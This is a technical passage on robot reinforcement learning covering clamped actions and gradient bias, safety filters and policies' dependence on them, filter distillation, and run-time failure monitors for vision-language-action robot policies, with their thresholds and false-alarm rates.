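The training program has to store an action for every step. If it stores the raw action of 3.5, it calculates the slope for the action the policy drew, so the gradient is correct on average.

If the program stores the clamped 1 and treats it as an ordinary draw from the bell curve, the slope is 1 − 3 = −2 for every clamped action. A positive return then pushes the mean down and a negative return pushes it up, whether or not a full lean was a good idea. If every action earned the same return R, the correct average gradient would be zero, but this program would calculate about −2R. Most programs subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual return, from each return. This reduces the error but does not generally remove it.

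A critic that learns from stored experience, by contrast, needs to know which action produced the result. Hamilton and colleagues stored the corrected action in a task where a safety filter kept a pendulum upright. Policies trained with SAC, which learns from stored experience, scored about 985 out of 1,000 with the filter on or off. Policies trained with PPO scored 851 with the filter on and 307 with it off. They suspect that the corrections kept PPO from exploring other actions, but the mistaken slope could also explain the result.

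### Does clamping bias the gradient?

Two papers appear to disagree about whether clamping causes errors even when the program stores the raw action. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, argue that sampling actions from a bell curve biases the gradient because some of those actions can fall outside the limits. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, treat the usual gradient estimate as unbiased (correct on average) and object only to its noise.

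The difference comes down to the meaning of Q, the expected return after an action. For an upper limit h, Petrazzini and Antonelo calculate the bias by averaging this product over all raw actions a above the limit:

slope of log p(a) × [Q(s, h) − Q(s, a)]

If the environment clamps a to h, both actions have the same effect, so Q(s, a) = Q(s, h) and the bias is zero. The formula gives a bias only if Q(s, a) stands for the return that a would earn on a machine without a clamp. Fujita and Maeda are right about machines that clamp. The two rules for storing actions may add to the confusion, because storing the clamped action with the wrong slope does cause a bias.

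Petrazzini and Antonelo instead use the Beta distribution, which produces only numbers between 0 and 1, so the program can rescale them to the permitted range without clamping. They trained five PPO policies with each distribution to land a simulated spacecraft. When actions were sampled at random from the policies' distributions, the Beta policies averaged 274 and the bell-curve policies 219. This is a good reason to try a Beta distribution, but it isn't evidence of bias, because the two distributions also differ in shape, how they explore and how noisy their gradients are.

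### The clipped-action estimator and tanh

Fujita and Maeda remove some of the noise by changing the slope for actions outside the limits:

| Raw action | Slope used in the gradient |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower limit | Slope of log P(draw is at or below the lower limit) |
| Between the limits | Slope of log p(raw action), as usual |
| At or above the upper limit | Slope of log P(draw is at or above the upper limit) |

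With a mean of 3 and an upper limit of 1, every draw above 1 now contributes 0.055R to the gradient. This equals the average contribution of those draws under the usual formula, so the average gradient stays the same, but draws of 2.5 and 3.5 no longer push the mean in opposite directions.

Fujita and Maeda prove that their estimate is unbiased and never noisier than the usual one. For several joints, the proof assumes that the policy draws each joint's action independently given the observation. In a one-step test problem, they calculated both estimates 10,000 times from batches of five actions, and the averages were nearly equal. On simulated robots, the new estimate generally led to better policies. But it can't recover the missing information, and in the waist example the average gradient is still only -0.016.

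The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the clamped action. Designers sometimes break this assumption by penalizing large raw actions to stop the mean drifting away. In that case, Fujita and Maeda apply their formula only to later rewards and use the ordinary slope for the immediate one.

Another option is to draw a number z from the bell curve and use tanh(z) as the action. Each z then gives a different action, so the program has to account for how tanh stretches and squeezes the curve:

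log p(action) = log p(z) − log(1 − tanh²(z))

With tanh, z = 2.5 and z = 3.5 produce different actions, 0.987 and 0.998, so their returns can differ. But the actions are only a third of a degree apart at the waist. Some algorithms, including SAC, calculate how a small change in z would change the critic's estimate. At z = 3, tanh reduces this effect to about 1% of its size, while a clamp reduces it to zero. A tanh policy stuck near a limit can therefore still learn to move away from it, but only slowly.

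### Action aliasing

A safety filter causes the same problem, but its limits change with the state. In the earlier example of a car 15 metres from a wall, the projection filter changed raw accelerations of -2, 0 and 5 all to -2.5. The effect of this action aliasing on training depends on where the filter sits in the calculation. Markgraf and colleagues compare two arrangements.

In one arrangement, the training program treats the filter as part of the environment, and the critic evaluates raw actions. Accelerations of -2, 0 and 5 all lead to the same movement and reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value, as it does every acceleration above -2.5. TD3, an algorithm that improves a policy by following the slope of the critic's estimates, has no slope to follow in that range.

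In the other arrangement, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the critic evaluates only applied actions. Its graph need not be flat, but the program has to calculate the effect of the raw action in two parts:

effect of raw action on return = (effect of applied action on return) × (effect of raw action on applied action)

Changing the raw action from 0 to 0.1 leaves the applied action at -2.5, so the second factor is zero. Even if the critic correctly assigns a higher value to harder braking, the product is zero and the policy doesn't change.

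When a policy outputs several actions at once, correcting them removes the learning signal only in some directions. Suppose a filter limits the combined thrust of two rotors. If the policy requests too much, it can still learn how to divide the thrust between the rotors, but not that the total is too high. Where two limits meet at a corner, the signal can vanish in both directions.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best policy earns the same return in both arrangements. For A2C, which learns the value of states rather than actions, the training updates are also identical. For TD3 they differ. Where the true value is flat across actions, errors in the learned critic leave some slope, which can help the policy out of the flat region. A gradient calculated through the filter is exactly zero there, so it doesn't provide this help.

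The experiments fit this explanation. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment gave better average returns for drone stabilisation (-49 versus -66), obstacle avoidance (-34 versus -51) and building energy management (-16 versus -26). On a pendulum, the results were about equal.

### Penalising interventions

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

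training reward = reward − w × ‖raw action − applied action‖²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. For the car, with w = 0.1, a raw action of 5 costs 5.6, an action of 0 costs 0.6, and an action of -2 costs 0.025. The critic is no longer flat, and its slope leads the policy back towards the safe action.

The penalty also changes the task, because it discourages the policy from operating near the filter's limits even when that would be best. The table shows results for TD3 with the filter as part of the environment, averaged over seven training runs. Interventions are per episode.

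| Task | Return, no penalty | Interventions, no penalty | Return, w = 0.5 | Interventions, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -11.5 | 0.01 | -29.3 | 0 |
| Drone | -49.4 | 194 | -43.8 | 64 |
| Obstacles | -34.2 | 84 | -32.7 | 80 |
| Building energy | -16.1 | 17 | -20.0 | 0.4 |

The penalty helped in the drone task, where the safest position was also the goal. In the pendulum task, the filter almost never intervened, so the penalty had nothing to fix and the return got worse. In the obstacle task, an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the best path ran close to the filter's limits. Strengthening the penalty to w = 2 in that task lowered the return to -48 and, surprisingly, raised the number of interventions to 97.

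The right penalty weight w can be hard to find. With A2C on the pendulum, the average return was -177 without a penalty, -25 at w = 0.5 and -156 at w = 2.

If the filter is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward does not fix the zero factor. Researchers instead add the size of the correction to the training loss, but this brings raw actions only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates future penalties from the raw action, which can move the policy further inside the set. On the drone, its best setting raised the return from -66 to -44. With or without this remedy, training was 3 to 12 times slower when the filter was inside the policy.

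The returns are also a poor measure of how often the filter corrects the policy. For the drone, two policies had similar returns, -49 and -44, but the one at -49 needed three times as many corrections.

### Turning the filter off

The direct test of what a policy has learned is to switch its filter off and repeat the task. Hamilton and colleagues did this with 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. They tested every trained policy 100 times with its filter on and with it off.

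In one task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks and is about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. The table shows how often policies trained with PPO succeeded in a two-dimensional version of this task. The penalty was a small deduction for each step on which the filter intervened.

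| Filter used in training | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, with a formula for the safe set | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Switching, with a simulated backup | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Projection, with a formula for the safe set | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Projection, with a simulated backup | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

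Without a penalty, the groups of policies that scored higher with their filter on did worse with it off. An engineer who saw only the filter-on scores would have picked the policies least able to dock without the filter. The penalty reduced the gap between filter-on and filter-off scores for both projection filters, but helped much less with the simulated-backup switching filter.

The policies that fell from 92% to 34% were flying the spacecraft too fast. The filter intervened on 137 of the 483 steps in an average episode. With the filter off, an average episode lasted 176 steps, and the spacecraft broke a speed limit on 148 of them.

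Even the success rate with the filter off can be misleading, so a filter-off test should also count violations. With the filter off, the policies in the top row of the table broke a limit on 155 of 230 steps when trained without a penalty, although their success rates of 85% and 83% make them seem independent of the filter. When trained with the penalty, they broke a limit about once in 703 steps.

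Hamilton and colleagues say that a policy can become dependent on a filter only if it trains with one, but their results suggest a broader cause. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for breaking the limits succeeded 73% of the time when tested with the simulated-backup switching filter and 27% without it. Policies trained with the penalty but no filter succeeded 91% of the time with the filter and 93% without it. Nothing in training had discouraged the dependent policies from speeding. Training with a filter but no penalty has this effect, and a badly chosen reward can too.

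Hamilton and colleagues found that training with penalties and no filter was the most reliable method overall. This method lets the policy break the limits while it learns, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine. They recommend using a filter with a penalty when training has to stay safe.

Policies did not always come to depend on the filter. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained with a filter and no penalty succeeded every time with the filter on or off, and the filter never intervened in the final tests. The reward for keeping the pendulum upright already favoured the behaviour that the filter enforced. In three-dimensional docking with the simulated-backup switching filter, policies trained without a penalty performed poorly either way, succeeding 50% of the time with the filter and 44% without it. Policies trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter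 and 92% without it. Results also varied between seeds, so testing one policy would not show whether a training method causes dependence.

A filter can also make a good policy perform badly. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with a penalty but no filter succeeded 80% of the time when run without a filter. With a projection filter that simulated its backup, they succeeded 3% of the time, because the filter intervened on every step.

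### Teaching the policy what the filter does

Some researchers have recently tried to make the filter unnecessary after training. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. A central filter prevented collisions during training. For 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step and needed the position and planned action of every robot. A policy running separately on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds.

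When the filter was removed after ordinary training, policies trained with SAC brought every robot to its goal, but had a collision in 98.3% of episodes. The researchers give two reasons. Because of action aliasing, the critic overvalued unsafe actions whose consequences the filter had prevented. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to escape one.

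Gadipudi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning (IQL) to avoid the overvalued actions, because it evaluates only actions that the robots carried out. For the missing situations, they used *distillation*, in which one program learns to imitate another. They generated artificial positions with robots close together or heading for an obstacle, used the filter to calculate a safe action for each, and trained the policy to copy those actions. No robot had to be in danger, because the filter can do this for positions that never occurred.

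The table shows results with the filter off, averaged over three training runs of 100 episodes each. The researchers trained every policy with three robots and four obstacles, and also tested it with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots that reached their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
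| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

Distillation accounts for most of the gain in safety. Learning only from executed actions helped with three robots but failed completely in the crowded arena without distillation. The safety gain comes with somewhat fewer robots reaching their goals. There were no collisions in 300 episodes, which is strong evidence of safety but still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1%.

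An existing method that penalises interventions and movement towards obstacles did much worse. In the same three-robot setting, 44% of its episodes had a collision and 11% of the robots reached their goals. In a crowded arena, every route passes close to something, so the penalty discouraged the robots from moving at all.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors in copying the filter need not accumulate. In one example, a robot's policy sets its velocity directly, and each obstacle has a 7.5-centimetre buffer around it. The filter limits how fast the robot may approach, and inside the buffer it requires the robot to move away, faster the deeper it is. At the buffer's inner edge the required speed is 22.5 centimetres a second, so a policy that misses the rule by less than this at every step can't get through the buffer. The guarantee is much weaker for robots whose policies set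 acceleration, so the researchers relied on tests for those.

Up to five small drones also flew without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. But a distilled policy can only be as good as the filter it copies. If the machine's brakes are weaker than the filter's model of them, the policy will learn to brake too late, just as the filter does.

### Is dependence harmless if the filter is always on?

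An engineer could reply that how the policy behaves without its filter doesn't matter, because nobody intends to run it that way. Similarly, a walking policy trained with one motor driver may fall over with another, and nobody considers that a defect.

FAITH, the learned filter for humanoids, relies on this idea. The policy it corrects learns from the task reward alone, with no penalty for interventions. Zhang and colleagues proved that this method finds the best safe policy if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter never lets the machine leave the safe set and never changes an action that would keep it there.

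In a simulated driving task, training with the filter's corrections also raised the average return from 9.0 to 19.2 and the share of safe episodes from 98.4% to 100%, compared with training without them. A policy that has never experienced the corrections may choose a route that the filter keeps blocking, because it has had no chance to learn a way around.

This is a good argument for training with a permanent filter, but only if the filter is right. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the policy trained with FAITH behaves when the filter is off. The unfiltered humanoid in their comparison used a different policy.

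Real filters fail for the reasons given earlier, such as a wet road, a wrong distance reading or a reversed sign after the filter. Suppose a filter stops working in one episode out of 1,000. That would add about one collision per 1,000 episodes with the SAC policies from the robot experiment, and almost none with the distilled policies. One extra collision per 1,000 episodes may be acceptable for small warehouse robots, but not for aircraft.

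A policy's dependence on its filter also makes other faults harder to notice. Ten extra interventions caused by a faulty sensor will stand out in an episode if the filter normally intervenes once, but not if it normally intervenes 137 times.

A high score with the filter on is evidence about the policy and filter together, under the test conditions. It can't show whether the policy is sound, because a policy that rarely needs correcting can get the same score as one that would crash in almost every episode without the filter. In a simulator, an engineer can switch the filter off to find out. This may be too dangerous on a real machine, but the size and number of the corrections still give some indication of how much the policy relies on them.

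## Which run-time checks catch errors that a range check misses?

A range check compares a value with fixed limits. Other run-time checks compare it with something more informative, such as the previous action, a forecast of the robot's movement, the training data, the policy's last plan or the goal of the task. The alarms described earlier, which are based on clamped actions and rewards, work similarly. Comparing a value with recent ones takes only a few lines of code, but comparing it with the goal usually requires a second trained network.

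### Comparing a value with recent ones

A *rate check* raises an alarm if a value changes too much in one step. Suppose recordings of the healthy waist policy never contain a change of more than 0.2 between successive commands. If a sign reversal begins while the correct command is steady at 0.3, the command jumps to -0.3, a change of 0.6, and the check raises an alarm. The command is still -0.3 at the next step, so the alarm does not repeat. The check misses a reversal that was present from the start, because it produces no jump.

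Many control programs apply the same bound as a *rate limit*, which shrinks the jump instead of reporting it. With a limit of 0.2, the commands after the reversal would be 0.1, -0.1 and -0.3. The robot still falls, 40 milliseconds later, and the record of applied commands shows a smooth movement. Both the check and the rate limit are a problem in tasks that need full force, because the right command may jump from -1 to 1 in one step.

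Timestamps catch old observations. If the policy runs every 20 milliseconds, an observation more than 30 milliseconds old is late. The timestamp must record when the measurement was taken. If the software stamps each message on sending, a repeated observation gets a new timestamp and appears current. A counter that the sensor increments with each reading avoids this problem, works without synchronised clocks and also reveals skipped readings.

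If readings have no timestamp or counter, a program can check for values that have stopped changing. If noise makes each reading one of ten equally likely numbers, the chance that five readings in a row each match the one before is 1 in 100,000. A coarse sensor on a motionless joint can repeat a value for minutes, so the check works best on noisy signals or while the robot is moving. It should examine values before any clamp is applied.

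### Comparing the movement with a forecast

A *residual* is the difference between what a model predicted and what a sensor measured. Corrupted motor gains, which made the dancing humanoid fall, leave a residual. In the earlier example, a gain of 48 instead of 60 reduced the waist motor's torque from 9 newton-metres to 7.2. A trunk with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² would then gain 0.036 radians per second less speed in one step. This residual is about 0.7 in units of 0.05 radians per second.

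An alarm with a single-step limit of 1 never fires if the residual stays at 0.7. A *cumulative sum* alarm does, because it adds up small errors in the same direction:

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5, a steady residual of 0.7 raises the sum by 0.2 per step. The sum passes a threshold of 5 at the 26th step, about half a second after the fault began. When residuals are below 0.5, the sum falls back towards zero, so small errors in a healthy robot don't build up. A second sum with the sign of the residual reversed catches errors in the other direction.

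A large error triggers the same alarm much sooner. If the software reverses a command of 0.3, the model predicts a gain of 0.18 radians per second to the right, but the sensor measures a gain of 0.18 to the left. The residual is 7.2, and the alarm fires after one step. This works only if the model starts from the policy's raw action and applies the intended rescaling and clamping itself. If the model receives the reversed command instead, it predicts the same gain to the left that the sensor measures, so the residual is zero.

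The residual is also close to zero if the policy itself output -0.3. The model predicts that the trunk will lean left, and the trunk does, so the check misses the bad decision, although it can detect faulty execution. It can also miss a constant sensor error. If a car's distance sensor always reads 3 metres too high, the measured distance still shrinks at the predicted rate.

Engineers can also train the forecasting model. RAPT, a monitor originally designed for humanoid robots, predicts the robot's next body readings from its past readings and actions. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compared RAPT with their own monitor on real robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5. They scored each monitor on how well it separated failed runs from successful ones, with 1 being perfect. RAPT averaged 0.85 for X-VLA and 0.71 for π0.5, while their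 monitor averaged 0.94 and 0.77. On a kitchen task with X-VLA, RAPT scored 0.52 and their monitor scored 1.00. RAPT probably scored lower partly because an arm can move exactly as predicted and still miss the object.

### Comparing the observation with the training data

*Novelty detection* looks for inputs unlike those in training. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, which takes account of how readings vary together:

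d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two readings each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, with a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 1.5, d is 1.5, but if one is 1.5 and the other is -1.5, d is 6.7, because the two were almost never that far apart in training. A separate range check on each reading would accept both cases.

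Seligmann and colleagues calculate this distance from the numbers that enter the policy's last layer, which reflect the camera images and the instruction as well as the joint angles. Their software finds the averages and covariances in one pass through the training data and needs no examples of failure.

In the kitchen task, this part of the monitor caught all of X-VLA's failures but only 1% of π0.5's. The alarm threshold came from only 20 successful runs, which may explain some of the difference.

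A more basic weakness of novelty checks is that an unfamiliar input need not lead to failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a Mahalanobis check on OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, and measured its *balanced accuracy*. This is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not, so guessing scores 50%. The check scored 67% on tasks it had learned from and 51% on new ones. A general-purpose robot often meets new tasks, so novelty alone is a weak predictor of whether it will fail.

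Disagreement between models is another sign of unfamiliar input, and the safety filter of Eisele and colleagues uses it. This check has the same weakness if the models share faulty data. An engineer can train five policies from different seeds and compare their commands. Commands between 0.28 and 0.33 suggest a familiar situation, while commands spread from -0.4 to 0.6 suggest that the training data did not determine what the command should be.

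A check can measure the spread of several actions sampled from one policy, which avoids training extra policies. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection across many tasks, tests this method with ten samples per step. It reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The spread of the sampled actions averaged 71% on both familiar and new tasks in simulation. Drawing ten samples made one policy 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

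### Comparing successive plans

Many robot policies output a short plan, called an *action chunk*, carry out the first part and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Suppose a policy plans hand positions of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 centimetres and carries out the first two. If the next plan begins with 14, 16 and 18, the plans agree. If it begins with 8, 6 and 4, they differ by an average of 10 centimetres, although every position is within the robot's reach.

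Agia's Sentinel is a monitor that needs no examples of failure. Its consistency test, STAC, samples many plans and measures how much their distribution changes from one planning step to the next. A robot can be stuck while its plans stay consistent, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge progress from video.

Later monitors use only the one plan that the policy already produces. Seligmann and colleagues average the differences between overlapping positions and divide by the range of movement in the new plan. A disagreement of 1 centimetre therefore scores 0.5 in a delicate 2-centimetre movement, but only 0.05 in a 20-centimetre sweep. Because policies sometimes switch between two good plans, the software smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of one tenth. This prevents some false alarms but delays real ones, since the score takes seven plans to move halfway to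 its new level after a lasting change.

The plan-consistency test did best when a failing robot made fast, jerky movements. The novelty test tended to do better when the robot repeated the same failed attempt or fell back on default movements that didn't suit the situation. The full VLA-FAIL monitor raises an alarm if either test does, and it adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

The monitor in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the policy's actions and the written task description. For each plan, it calculates the mean squared difference between that plan and the previous one where they overlap, and the overall size of the commanded actions. A small network with about 24,000 parameters turns the history of these two numbers, together with the task description, into a probability of failure. The network was trained on up to 50 runs per task, each labelled only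 as a success or a failure.

Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe had an AUC of 71% to 76% on new tasks and 70% to 83% on familiar tasks in four simulated settings. Early actions evidently contain some information about a coming failure. OpenVLA outputs only one action at a time, so there is no overlap to compare, and the consistency measure reduces to a rate check on the change between successive actions.

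### Comparing the run with its goal

A policy can repeat the same mistake smoothly, with consistent plans and a familiar view. Catching this requires an estimate of whether the task is going well. *SAFE* trains a small network to compute a failure score from the policy's internal features. In a plot of one policy's features, those from failing runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed. The network adds less than a millisecond per step.

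Its training labels create a form of the credit assignment problem, because each run has only one label, success or failure, and training applies that label to every step. If a robot picks up a cup correctly and drops it ten seconds later, the network learns to associate the correct grasp with failure.

In training, Hide-and-Seek requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. It then treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure and widens the gap between the average scores before and after that point. On OpenVLA, this raised balanced accuracy by 19 percentage points over giving every step in a run the same label.

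*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) monitors the run with two networks outside the policy. One scores the current camera images. The other takes the policy's proposed actions, predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change, and scores the predicted result. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm before the robot carries out a bad action, whereas a residual check has to wait to compare its forecast with what happened.

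The second network does use the actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the network's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. With the bag in the robot's left hand, a monitor of this kind could in principle predict the fall that -0.3 would cause, but only if it had learned from similar falls.

General vision-language models can judge video without special training, but they are slow. At each step, Park and colleagues asked one whether the robot was failing. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek, and took 2.3 seconds per judgement. A robot that receives 50 commands a second would carry out about 115 in that time.

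### How well the monitors work

All five monitors below watch vision-language-action models on robots that handle objects.

| Monitor | Input | Training data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The policy's internal features | Successful and failed runs | Simulated tasks and 13 real tasks |
| VLA-FAIL | Internal features and successive plans | The policy's own training data | Simulated tasks and six real tasks |
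| Hide-and-Seek | Internal features | Successful and failed runs | Simulated tasks and two groups of real tasks |
| ReAP | Camera images and proposed actions | Successful and failed runs | Simulated tasks and three real tasks |
| ActProbe | Planned actions and the task description | Successful and failed runs | Simulated tasks and two real tasks |

The researchers report their results in different ways:

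| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Average AUC in simulation of 81–82% on familiar tasks and 77–78% on new ones | AUC covers all thresholds, so it implies no single rate | One version was late by 27% of the run in a test by Park and colleagues |
| VLA-FAIL | 33–100% of failures on five real tasks | 0–33% of successful runs | Combined with precision in a single score |
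| Hide-and-Seek | Balanced accuracy of 71–89% in simulation and 91–97% on real robots | Thresholds aim for at most 15–25% of successful runs | Alarm 2–8% of the run before the failure began, in one set of simulated tasks |
| ReAP | Balanced accuracy of 77–87% in simulation and 71–90% on real robots | Thresholds aim for at most 5–25% of successful runs in simulation | Alarm 31–59% of the way through failed simulated runs, counting a miss as 100% |
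| ActProbe | AUC of 70–83% in simulation; 11 of 24 real trials judged correctly | Threshold for the real trials aims for at most 15% of successful runs | AUC uses only the first quarter of each run |

The monitors can't be reliably ranked by these figures. An AUC averages over all thresholds, while balanced accuracy depends on the threshold chosen. A balanced accuracy of 85% could mean that a monitor catches 95% of failures and interrupts 25% of successes, or that it catches 75% and interrupts 5%. The warning times are not directly comparable either, because Park and colleagues average over detected failures only, and a language model marked when each failure began.

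The same monitor can get different results in different studies. Park and colleagues tested one version of SAFE with OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks and found a balanced accuracy of 82% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. Liu and colleagues used the same version, policy and tasks and reported 69%. The studies used different runs and threshold settings. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, although the researchers were usually testing their own monitor against others.

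The VLA-FAIL results with zero false alarms include a block-stacking test in which only about 2% of runs succeeded, so the monitor had almost no successful runs to interrupt by mistake. In the simulated tests, the combined monitor sometimes caught fewer failures than one of its two parts did alone. That can't happen if the monitor raises an alarm whenever either part does and the thresholds stay the same, so the real-robot figures are the safer guide.

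### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by *conformal calibration*. In its simplest form, which Huang and colleagues use, the engineer records n successful runs, takes the highest failure score in each and sorts these scores from low to high. The threshold is the score at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution, and it promises nothing about how many failures the monitor will catch.

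Small calibration sets give poor thresholds. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. One odd but successful run can raise it so much that the check misses most failures, as Seligmann and colleagues warn about their own results. If all 20 runs were unusually smooth, the threshold will instead be too low. The 5% limit on false alarms holds on average over many possible calibration sets, and about one set in ten would give a false-alarm rate above 11%.

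A threshold can also vary over time. Park and colleagues set it at each moment to the average score of successful runs plus a margin, which is wider where those scores vary more. With the policy π0 on new tasks, this threshold had a balanced accuracy of 89%, compared with 71% for a fixed threshold of 0.5. The method is harder to apply when runs differ greatly in length, because the same moment can belong to different stages of the task. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold for this reason.

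Every version assumes that the calibration runs and future successful runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so deployment conditions must resemble calibration conditions. A new camera position, a worn gearbox or a retrained policy can break this assumption without triggering an error message. Park and colleagues note that the assumption holds only approximately when they calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones.

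The real-robot test of ActProbe departed much further from the assumption. Huang and colleagues trained the monitor and set its threshold on a simulated robot arm, then applied both to recordings from a real humanoid with new objects. ActProbe classified 6 of 12 trials correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, about as many as random guessing would. The other two monitors did worse, with 1 and 5 correct out of 24. Huang and colleagues don't report missed failures and false alarms separately, but the result is a good reason to recalibrate on the real machine.

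Like the replay test and the reward test, calibration also can't expose a fault that was already present in the recordings.

### How often false alarms occur

At 50 steps a second, a check with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 steps raises one false alarm every 200 seconds on average, or 144 in an eight-hour shift. Reducing that to one per shift would require a rate of 1 in 1.44 million steps. If false alarms are independent, a ten-second run at the original rate has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. That matches a conformal calibration with α = 0.05, where α applies to the whole run.

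A cumulative sum works much better than a single-step limit at such low rates. Suppose the residual has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent from step to step, and a fault shifts its average from 0 to 0.7. The table shows approximate detection times when each alarm is set to the same false-alarm rate. The cumulative sum uses an allowance of 0.5.

| One false alarm every | Single-step limit | Time to detect the fault | Cumulative-sum threshold | Time to detect the fault |
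|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 3.7 | 16 seconds | 7.4 | 0.6 seconds |
| 24 hours | 5.0 | 47 minutes | 13.4 | 1.2 seconds |

With the earlier threshold of 5, the cumulative sum would raise a false alarm about every 19 seconds. Real noise is rarely independent from one reading to the next, because vibration or a loose cable can disturb many readings in a row. Engineers should therefore check these false-alarm times against recordings of the healthy robot.

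Running several checks together increases false alarms. When the policy π0.5 performed a drawer task, the two parts of VLA-FAIL raised false alarms in 25% and 12% of successful runs. Together they raised false alarms in 33% of successful runs and caught 69% of failures, compared with 61% for the better of the two alone.

The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and interrupts 5% of successful runs. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If half of the runs fail, about 95% are correct. In the simulated tests of Park and colleagues, the policies failed in 16% to 60% of runs. A monitor whose alarms are mostly correct in such a test can raise mostly false alarms when used with a more reliable policy.

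### What should happen after an alarm

The best response depends partly on which check fired. After a stale reading, the software can wait one or two steps for a new one and, if none arrives, switch to a backup that doesn't use that sensor. A large residual suggests the machine isn't carrying out commands properly, so a backup that relies on the same motors and model may fail too. Slowing down or stopping is better if the machine can do so safely. An alarm about novelty or inconsistent plans can come from either a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar situation. If the other checks find nothing wrong with the readings or the movement, the robot may be able to back away and try again.

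A person can take over only if the warning comes early enough. Hide-and-Seek's average warning of 2% to 8% of a run is 0.4 to 1.6 seconds in a 20-second task. That may be enough time for an automatic pause, but probably not for someone who was looking elsewhere to take over.

The monitor's score can also help choose a better action. Park and colleagues sampled several plans from π0 at each decision and carried out the one with the lowest failure score, and the success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. Selecting plans this way will tend to favor those that the monitor wrongly approves, so a different kind of check becomes more useful.

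False alarms do less harm in simulated training. Huang and colleagues ended runs early when ActProbe predicted failure with high confidence, and reached the usual final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulation steps. Some of that gain came from starting a new run immediately after each success, which the standard program did not do. They also retrained the monitor after every policy update, because the signs of failure change as the policy improves.

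When an alarm changes what the robot does, it is hard to tell whether the alarm was false. If the robot stops, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their real-robot tests by recording alarms without acting on them. An engineer can do the same for the first few hundred supervised runs to measure the false-alarm rate before letting alarms affect the robot. The software should also save the observations, raw and applied actions, and scores from the seconds before each alarm for later replay.

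### Which check catches which fault

Most entries in this table follow from how the checks work, because few experiments have tested these combinations. "Task monitor" means a learned monitor such as SAFE, Hide-and-Seek or ReAP. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can miss failures with familiar features and consistent actions, such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. None of the checks catches the mistakes in the last row, which are of this kind and also look like success to a task monitor.

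| Fault | Recent values | Forecast | Training data | Successive plans | Task monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old observation delivered again | Yes, with a timestamp or counter from the sensor | Sometimes, while the robot moves | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if the task suffers |
| Sign reversed after the policy | Only when the reversal begins | Yes, if the forecast uses the raw action | Once the robot reaches an unusual position | Sometimes | Often, but late |
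| Corrupted motor gains | No | Yes, with a cumulative sum | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if the task suffers |
| Sensor with a constant error | Only when the error begins | Rarely | Only if the reading looks unusual | Rarely | Sometimes, from a separate camera |
| Unfamiliar floor or load | No | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
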